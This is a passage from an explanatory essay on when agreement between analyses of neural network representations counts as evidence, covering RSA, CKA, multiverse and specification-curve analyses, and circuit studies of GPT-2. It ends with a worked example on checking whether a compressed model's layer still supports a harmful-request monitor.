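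Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods are mathematically related. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) added linear CKA to their test of how well similarity measures separate families of image networks. CKA scored 3.91 and RSA scored 3.95, as expected for two nearly equivalent measures, so the CKA result adds little to the RSA result. Soft matching provides better corroboration because it compares individual units.

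In the Hivemind dispute, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between their plots, variance analysis and clustering is limited as evidence, because the three "share one instrument" in that they all use embeddings.

Using methods with nothing obvious in common reduces these problems, but two results that each support a conclusion can still count against it when combined. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder are from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 0.33.

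Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, but something similar could happen with a subtle property such as honesty. A decoder with perfect accuracy would support the claim that a model represents honesty, and so would two clusters that match the labels. But if both results are perfect, a difference in formatting between the honest and dishonest prompts may explain them better.

### Analyses chosen after the results

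The calculation with three positives assumes that the researcher ran exactly three analyses. Suppose the researcher instead ran five independent analyses and reported three positive ones. A reader who learned this would know only that at least three of the five were positive. That happens 94% of the time if the structure exists and 16% of the time if it doesn't, so the probability that the structure exists rises to 0.59 instead of 0.83.

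If the structure exists, at least three of ten analyses will almost certainly be positive, but this also happens 62% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the structure exists, given at least three positives, is then only 0.29, even if no individual analysis is faulty.

Triangulation as epidemiologists describe it limits this kind of selection. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes it as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches, carry them out together and interpret the results as a set. A network researcher could do the same by writing down the analyses, the layer and the criterion for a positive result before looking at any scores. Schaeffer and colleagues took a step in this direction by fixing all twelve of their metaphor topics before collecting data.

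Choosing analyses in advance does not make them independent. If a researcher plans to run both RSA and CKA on the same inputs, agreement between them is little more evidence than either result alone.

### When the results disagree

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that the agreement argument helps least when scientists most need guidance. He argues that evidence from several methods usually conflicts, and he calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases. His example is influenza, where the difficulty came from having more kinds of evidence. Clinical experience suggested that it spreads through close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it could also spread through the air.

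Stegenga distinguishes inconsistency, where two methods support opposite answers to one question, from incongruity, where their results are not directly comparable. Much of the disagreement between network analyses is incongruity. In the four-input example, a decoder recovers property B and the k-means clusters do not reflect it, but both results are correct because they answer different questions.

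Probabilities could be used to combine results that are genuinely inconsistent. With the same numbers as before, the structure has a probability of 0.34 after two positive results and one negative, slightly less than after a single positive. But this calculation requires error rates, and Stegenga complains that scientists lack a principled way to combine different kinds of evidence.

Network researchers can estimate their methods' error rates more easily than epidemiologists can, because they can build networks with known structure and count how often each method detects it. They can also estimate false positive rates from null baselines. But error rates from one kind of network may not apply to another, as CKA's uneven results in the tests by Klabunde and colleagues showed.

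Disagreement between two analyses may also be very weak evidence, depending on their error rates. Suppose a decoder gives a positive result for 95% of real structures and 50% of absent ones, while a clustering method does so for 40% and 5%. If the prior probability that a structure is real is 0.2 and the two results are conditionally independent, two positives raise the probability to 0.79. A positive decoder result with a negative clustering result gives 0.23, almost the same as the prior. The clustering method misses most real structures, so a negative result from it is only weak evidence that a structure is absent.

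Wu and colleagues instead combined similarity measures without specifying error rates. Their method turns each measure's scores into a graph that links similar networks. It then repeatedly updates each graph using the average of the others, which strengthens links that several measures support and weakens isolated ones. The combined graph separated the families of image networks more sharply than any single measure did. But this method treats agreement as a sign of correctness, so including two closely related measures could give one type of similarity too much influence.

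*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) uses clinical research to defend robustness against Stegenga's criticism. Lawlor and colleagues also find inconsistent results useful, because knowing the biases of each approach can help researchers decide what to study next. Inconsistent results were useful in the debate about whether networks converge on one representation. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap disagreed, which showed that part of the two measures' earlier agreement was due to layer width.

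### Can reanalysis add evidence without new data?

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that if several models share a core assumption but simplify in different ways, and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised this in 1993. According to Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, they argued that models with a common core can't be independent, and objected that comparing models with one another is a nonempirical form of confirmation because it involves no new observations.

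Philosophers have defended Levins in different ways. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* answers the criticisms with a new account of how modellers use robustness analysis. Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* (2022) argues that agreement among models supports a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments, because the source of evidence makes no difference in confirmation theory.

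Analysing one set of activations in several ways combines observation with calculation. The activations are observations, so even a single decoder provides empirical evidence. But clustering them afterwards is another calculation on the same numbers, and someone with unlimited computing power could work out the result from the activation matrix without running it. Researchers don't have that power, so they can still learn from the clustering whether their conclusion depends on the decoder's assumptions.

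Orzack and Sober's objection therefore limits what reanalysis can achieve, but doesn't make it worthless. If the inputs are unrepresentative or the labels track the wrong property, further calculations on the same matrix may all repeat the mistake. New inputs can expose the mistake, even if the researcher reuses the same method.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues that a second method is useful when it rules out a competing explanation for the first result, and that independence is the wrong way to describe this. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown first saw it in pollen from one plant and wondered whether the pollen's shape caused it. Pollen from other plants moved in the same way, which ruled out that explanation. Mineral particles moved too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experiments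 varied the fluid, the container and the lighting. Eventually the best remaining explanation was that the fluid consists of moving molecules.

These experiments were far from independent, because Brown used much of the same set-up each time and a fault in it could have affected them all. Each experiment was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. According to Schupbach, a new method rules out a rival explanation when the hypothesis strongly predicts a positive result and the rival strongly predicts a negative one.

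The gain depends on how plausible the rival still was. Suppose that the hypothesis H and its rivals can't be true together, that the new result rules out one rival completely, and that every remaining explanation predicts the new result as well as H does. Schupbach's formula then simplifies to

new probability of H = old probability of H / (1 − old probability of the rival)

Ruling out a rival with a probability of 0.3 raises the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.57, but ruling out one with a probability of 0.01 hardly changes it, however different the new method is. Schupbach also shows how evidence can support H when H and a rival could both be true but accepting one would leave the other with nothing to explain.

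Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that independence doesn't justify the great confidence people often place in agreement. They still argue that conditional independence is enough for agreement to add some support, but concede that researchers will often struggle to tell whether this condition holds. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) questions how far Schupbach's account applies to agreement among models.

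For network analyses, Schupbach's account is more practical than a requirement of independence, because researchers can list rival explanations and work out what each one predicts. But they can't rule out a rival that nobody has thought of. The group-selection models, for example, all had flaws that their makers had not noticed.

### One property, three analyses

Suppose a researcher claims that a layer arranges film reviews by how favourable they are, from one star to five. There are several rival explanations:

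- The layer has lost the reviewer's verdict.
- It keeps the verdict, but only along a minor direction, like property B.
- It puts favourable and unfavourable reviews in two groups and ignores degrees.
- It arranges reviews by how many words of praise and criticism they contain, whatever the verdict.

A linear decoder that predicts the verdict on held-out reviews rules out the first of these explanations. It doesn't rule out the minor-direction explanation, because a decoder trained with labels can find and amplify such a direction.

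K-means with two clusters uses no labels, so if the verdict lay along a minor direction, the clusters would probably follow something else, as Farquhar and colleagues' clusters followed "Banana" and "Shed". Clusters that match the verdicts are good evidence that the verdict is prominent, but they don't show that the layer represents degrees.

RSA can test whether a layer represents degrees of sentiment by correlating the distances between reviews with the differences in their star ratings, but a high correlation isn't enough. If four reviews have one, two, four and five stars, and the layer puts the first two at one point and the last two at another, the distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the rating differences, although the layer only separates low-rated reviews from high-rated ones. A high score on this version of RSA therefore doesn't show whether the layer represents degrees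 or only two groups.

A better test compares reviews only within each group, favourable or unfavourable. If the layer represents only these two groups, distances within each group should be unrelated to the ratings. If it also represents how favourable a review is, five-star reviews should on average be closer to one another than to four-star reviews.

The table uses invented starting values to show how the claim's probability would change if each result completely ruled out one rival explanation and the remaining explanations predicted that result equally well.

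| Evidence | Rival it rules out | Starting probability of the rival | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.15 |
| Decoder | verdict lost | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| K-means | minor direction | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| RSA within groups | two groups without degrees | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| New reviews | counting words | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The remaining 0.05 of the initial probability covers explanations that nobody has listed. After the three analyses agree, the probability of the claim is still only about 0.5. Adding CKA on the same reviews probably wouldn't change that, because word counting could also produce a high CKA score.

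The last step needs reviews whose wording conflicts with their verdict, such as praise for a horror film that describes it as "horrible" and "sickening". The researcher could apply the original decoder to these reviews without retraining it. In this example, that test adds more evidence than applying a third method to the old reviews.

Later layers might still ignore this arrangement of the reviews. Ruling that out would take a removal or steering experiment.

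## Studies that run many analyses of the same data

Three agreeing analyses may still be a lucky selection from the many that a researcher could have run. A multiverse analysis instead runs every combination of choices that the researcher considers defensible, and reports all the results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, divide the work into four steps:

1. List the decisions that could have gone differently.
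2. Find legitimate alternatives for each decision.
3. Combine the alternatives, and drop combinations that are implausible or invalid.
4. Run the analysis for every remaining combination.

The researcher can then see how widely the results vary and which choice accounts for the variation.

### A multiverse of eight analyses

For example, of the small networks, X has the units 5a and b, Y has a and b, and Z has only a. To decide whether X is more similar to Y or to Z, a researcher can either keep the original activations or standardise each unit, and then use any of four measures.

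| Measure | Original: X and Y | Original: X and Z | Standardised: X and Y | Standardised: X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Pearson | 0.53 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 0.735 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.71 |

Suppose a researcher runs eight analyses of the same data. All four analyses of standardised activations favour Y. Of the four analyses of unstandardised activations, three favour Z and one is a tie. The disagreement comes from how the analyses treat scale, so the researcher only has to decide whether scale matters for the question.

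The count of four out of eight means little in itself, because no analysis would have favoured Y if the researcher hadn't thought of standardising. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that researchers can still add or omit analyses selectively, and proposes collecting the options from many people. Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering the most important combinations, because choosing them can also affect the result.

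### Finding the choice that matters

*Increasing Transparency through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced multiverse analysis with two psychology studies. The original researchers had reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. In the first study, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) was 0.012.

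Steegen and colleagues listed five choices, including which days counted as fertile and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. Excluding inconsistent combinations of these choices left 120 analyses. Only seven of these gave a p-value below 0.05, and six would be expected to if there were no effect.

In the second study, 88 of 210 analyses were significant. Most of the significant results disappeared when women who were dating counted as being in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues suggest rewording the ambiguous answer in future studies, which would remove that choice and leave 70 combinations. Preregistration alone would not have exposed the problem, because it fixes one combination without showing the results of the others.

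Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a closely related method that shows the results of all the analyses in one graph and adds a joint test. The test is needed because the analyses share data, so one chance pattern can make many of them significant. A researcher can shuffle the data to remove any real effect, rerun every analysis, and check how often the shuffled data give at least as many significant results as the real data. Simonsohn and colleagues (2020) applied specification-curve analysis to three published findings and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

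### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

A multiverse analysis includes only the choices the researcher thought of. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) instead gave the same data to 70 teams and asked them to use their normal methods. The data came from 108 people who made risky decisions during fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each team had up to 100 days to give a yes-or-no answer on each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

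No two teams used the same sequence of processing steps. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and for each of three others, 5.7% did. For the remaining five, the share ranged from 21.4% to 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority; the maximum possible is 50%.

The teams' maps of brain activity agreed better than their answers. Within the largest group of similar maps, the average correlation was between 0.44 and 0.85, depending on the hypothesis, yet teams in that group gave different answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps statistically, they found support for four hypotheses, three of which most teams had rejected. Combining analyses can clearly show a weak effect that falls just short of significance in most of them, so a majority vote can be a poor summary.

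Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps opposite to most of the others. Four of those teams had failed to separate the effect of possible winnings from general activity during the task, so their results shouldn't count as coming from a defensible alternative analysis. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse analysis assumes every pipeline is correct, so a faulty one can make a sound result look fragile.

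Analysts disagree more in some studies than in others. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which used light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, at least 80% of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the whole sample. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports much wider disagreement among 71 social-science teams. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Neither the researchers' competence nor their prior beliefs explained the variation.

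### RSA on recordings of people looking at objects

Sen Sarma, Boruah and Srivastava (2025), in *How Robust Are fMRI- and EEG-Based Representational Similarity Analysis?*, applied specification-curve analysis to RSA. They used fMRI scans and EEG recordings, which measure voltages on the scalp, of people looking at pictures from THINGS, a large collection of object images.

For fMRI, they varied these choices:

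- how to normalise the signal within each scanning run (three options) and across runs (four)
- whether to apply a further standardisation (two)
- how to select the curve describing the blood-flow response (two)
- how to mark out each brain region (seven)

Together these give 336 combinations, including the original one. For EEG, they varied the electrodes, the amount of data held out when training decoders, and the time after the picture appeared, which gave 250 combinations.

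In the fMRI test, a combination passed if its RDM resembled the original pipeline's RDM significantly more than RDMs from shuffled data did. Only 126 of the 335 alternative combinations (38%) passed. All 250 EEG combinations passed a similar test.

Sen Sarma and colleagues looked for the choice behind the fMRI results by fitting a decision tree, which predicts an outcome through a series of questions about the choices. The most informative choice was how the brain regions were defined. Researchers locate a region such as the face area by finding points that respond more to faces than to objects in separate scanning runs. With five runs and no normalisation across runs, all 12 combinations passed if the region included only points found in every map, and all 12 failed if it included points found in any map. But no single setting guaranteed a pass, and even the stricter definition failed in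 all 12 combinations that converted the signal to percentage changes across runs.

The gap between 38% for fMRI and 100% for EEG doesn't prove that EEG is more reliable. The EEG choices did not include filtering or other early processing steps, and had no equivalent of the fMRI choice of how to define a region. The fMRI results came from one person and the EEG results from five. To pass the fMRI test, a result also had to resemble the original RDM, which could itself be wrong. The null baselines used only 19 shuffles for fMRI and 10 for EEG, too few for a simple ranking to reach the study's significance threshold of 0.025.

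Sen Sarma and colleagues then retested an earlier claim that networks trained on both images and text resemble the hippocampus more than networks trained on images or text alone. The reported advantage was not significant in any of their 52 pipelines, and in half of them image-only networks resembled the hippocampus significantly more than the combined networks did. In the neighbouring parahippocampal area, the combined networks were a significantly better match than the image-only networks in 13 pipelines and a significantly worse one in 10.

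The 52 pipelines combined 13 ways of normalising the data with two ways of selecting the response curve and two ways of selecting points in the brain. The opposing results came in groups of 13, so the choice of response curve and brain points may have determined their direction. These results are strong evidence that processing choices can reverse an RSA result, but weaker evidence against the original claim, because none of the pipelines was the original one and only two networks had been trained on both images and text.

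### Circuits in a language model

Researchers can also use multiverse analysis to test explanations of how a network produces a behaviour. One such explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that researchers propose is responsible for the behaviour. To find a circuit, they estimate how much disrupting each connection would change the behaviour, then keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.

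In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small, an older language model with 32,491 connections between its components, for circuits that identify an indirect object. An example of the task is completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale ran the search with 15,840 combinations of analysis choices, including how to score connections, how to disrupt them, how to measure success and where to set the threshold for a circuit. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold.

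A fixed program converted each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether early, middle or late layers contributed most. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim was that the circuit was widely distributed and in early layers (41.1%), followed by the claim that it was sparse and in late layers (28.5%). Standardising the measure of success, the most influential choice, still left claims differing in 59.4% of pairs.

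Circuit size accounts for much of this variation. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the layer band still changed in 27.1% of pairs. This average combines very different cases, as the flip rates for four of the sizes show. (The flip rate is the share of same-sized pairs with different claims.)

| Connections | Circuits found | Flip rate, found circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
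|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same claim. Across all smaller sizes combined, about 45% of pairs of circuits of the same size led to different claims.

With circuit size held fixed, claims from random circuits differed in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 27.5% for circuits found by the search, so the search did find some consistent structure. Pooling all sizes made random circuits seem more consistent than those found by the search, with claims differing in only 67.7% of pairs. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch all 156 components and therefore always produce the same claim, which lowers the pooled rate without making them better explanations.

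Mahale tested whether different circuits carry out the same computation by comparing which examples each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but after correcting for chance, agreement was close to zero (0.015, where 1 is perfect), so the circuits were not interchangeable.

The circuits' accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, and both accuracy and agreement rose as circuits got larger. The smallest circuits apparently did little better than guessing between the two names, and many researchers would reject them as explanations. The largest were consistent, but a circuit with 10,000 connections includes almost a third of the network, which still leaves a lot to explain.

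Mahale asks whether companies could use such claims in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. He proposes accepting a claim only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. The most common claim here had 41.1% support, far below even his loosest requirement of 80%. This is a reasonable warning about the method, but the study covers one model and one task, and 52% of the circuits came from using a single measure of success.

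### Combining measures into one graph

To combine their similarity measures, Wu and colleagues used similarity network fusion, a method from the analysis of biological data. It has five steps:

1. For each measure v, average the scores in both directions and subtract the result from 1 to get a distance Q between every pair of networks.
2. Convert each distance into the weight of a link, W = exp(−Q²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²), where σ adjusts to how far apart nearby networks are.
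3. Normalise the weights to get a full graph P, and make a sparse version S that keeps only each network's links to its five nearest neighbours.
4. Replace each measure's P with S · (average P of the other measures) · Sᵀ, make it symmetric and slightly strengthen each network's link to itself.
5. Repeat step 4, then average the graphs from all the measures.

Step 4 strengthens the link between two networks if their neighbours under one measure are closely linked under the others.

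The fused graph separated the families of image networks with a d′ of 12.42, compared with 3.95 for RSA, the best single measure. Wu and colleagues also applied fusion to brain scans from four people, to test whether the same visual area in different people looked more alike than different areas did. Fusion gave a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times the best result from a single measure.

Some of the improvement may come from smoothing rather than from combining different kinds of evidence. Step 4 also smooths each graph by pulling neighbours together, which can sharpen groups even without new information. Wu and colleagues did not smooth the single measures or the plain average they used as a baseline. Applying the smoothing to RSA alone would show how much fusion gains from the other measures.

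Fusing similarity measures into one graph can also hide informative disagreements between them. Measures that align one network's units with another's separated the families less well as the allowed mappings became more flexible, with d′ falling from 3.59 for soft matching to 2.96 for Procrustes and 2.09 for linear predictivity. This suggests that the families differ more in their units and distances than in what a linear decoder could read from them.

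The groups also changed. RSA roughly separated convolutional networks from transformers, whereas the fused graph grouped together networks of both kinds that had learned without labels. The fused graph alone doesn't show which measures supported that grouping, and Wu and colleagues accept that researchers still need the individual measures to interpret the result. A weak link that only one measure supports could also reflect a real property that the others miss.

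### Working through a conflict

Suppose a safety monitor uses one layer of a language model to detect harmful requests, and the model has two compressed versions, Y and Z. The layer in Z is closer to the original by CKA, but the layer in Y is closer by linear predictivity. Four steps can resolve this conflict.

The analysis needs a more specific question than "Which version is more similar?" The monitor has to detect harmful requests, so the first question is whether a linear decoder can recover b. If the model itself should also refuse them, a second question is whether its later layers use b.

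When analyses conflict, the researcher can look for the difference between them that causes it. Unlike CKA, linear predictivity can undo a change in a unit's scale. The researcher can standardise the activations to check whether this difference causes the conflict. In the multiverse of eight analyses, that change alone gave Y the higher CKA score. Y's lower CKA score before standardising is no reason to reject Y, because scale doesn't affect whether a linear decoder can read b.

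Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend validating analysis pipelines on simulated data, where the correct answer is known. Here, the researcher can divide the first unit by 5 in one copy of X and delete b from another. As with the small networks, CKA wrongly scores the copy without b as more similar to X. Linear predictivity ranks the copies correctly, but its scores differ by only 0.04, which noise could easily obscure in a real layer. The accuracy of a decoder trained to detect b falls from 100% to 50% when b is missing, so the decoder is the best of the three methods for this question.

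Reversing the sign of the second unit tests whether the model's later layers use b. Suppose the original model's next layer computes 0.2x₁ + x₂. For an input with a = b = 1, the result is 1 + 1 = 2, and the reversal changes it to 0. If the next layer in the version with Y computes x₁ + x₂, the result also changes from 2 to 0, so that version still uses b. But if compression reduced the weight on x₂ to zero, the result would be 1 both before and after the reversal. The monitor would still detect harmful requests from Y's activations, even though the model's later layers would no longer respond to b.
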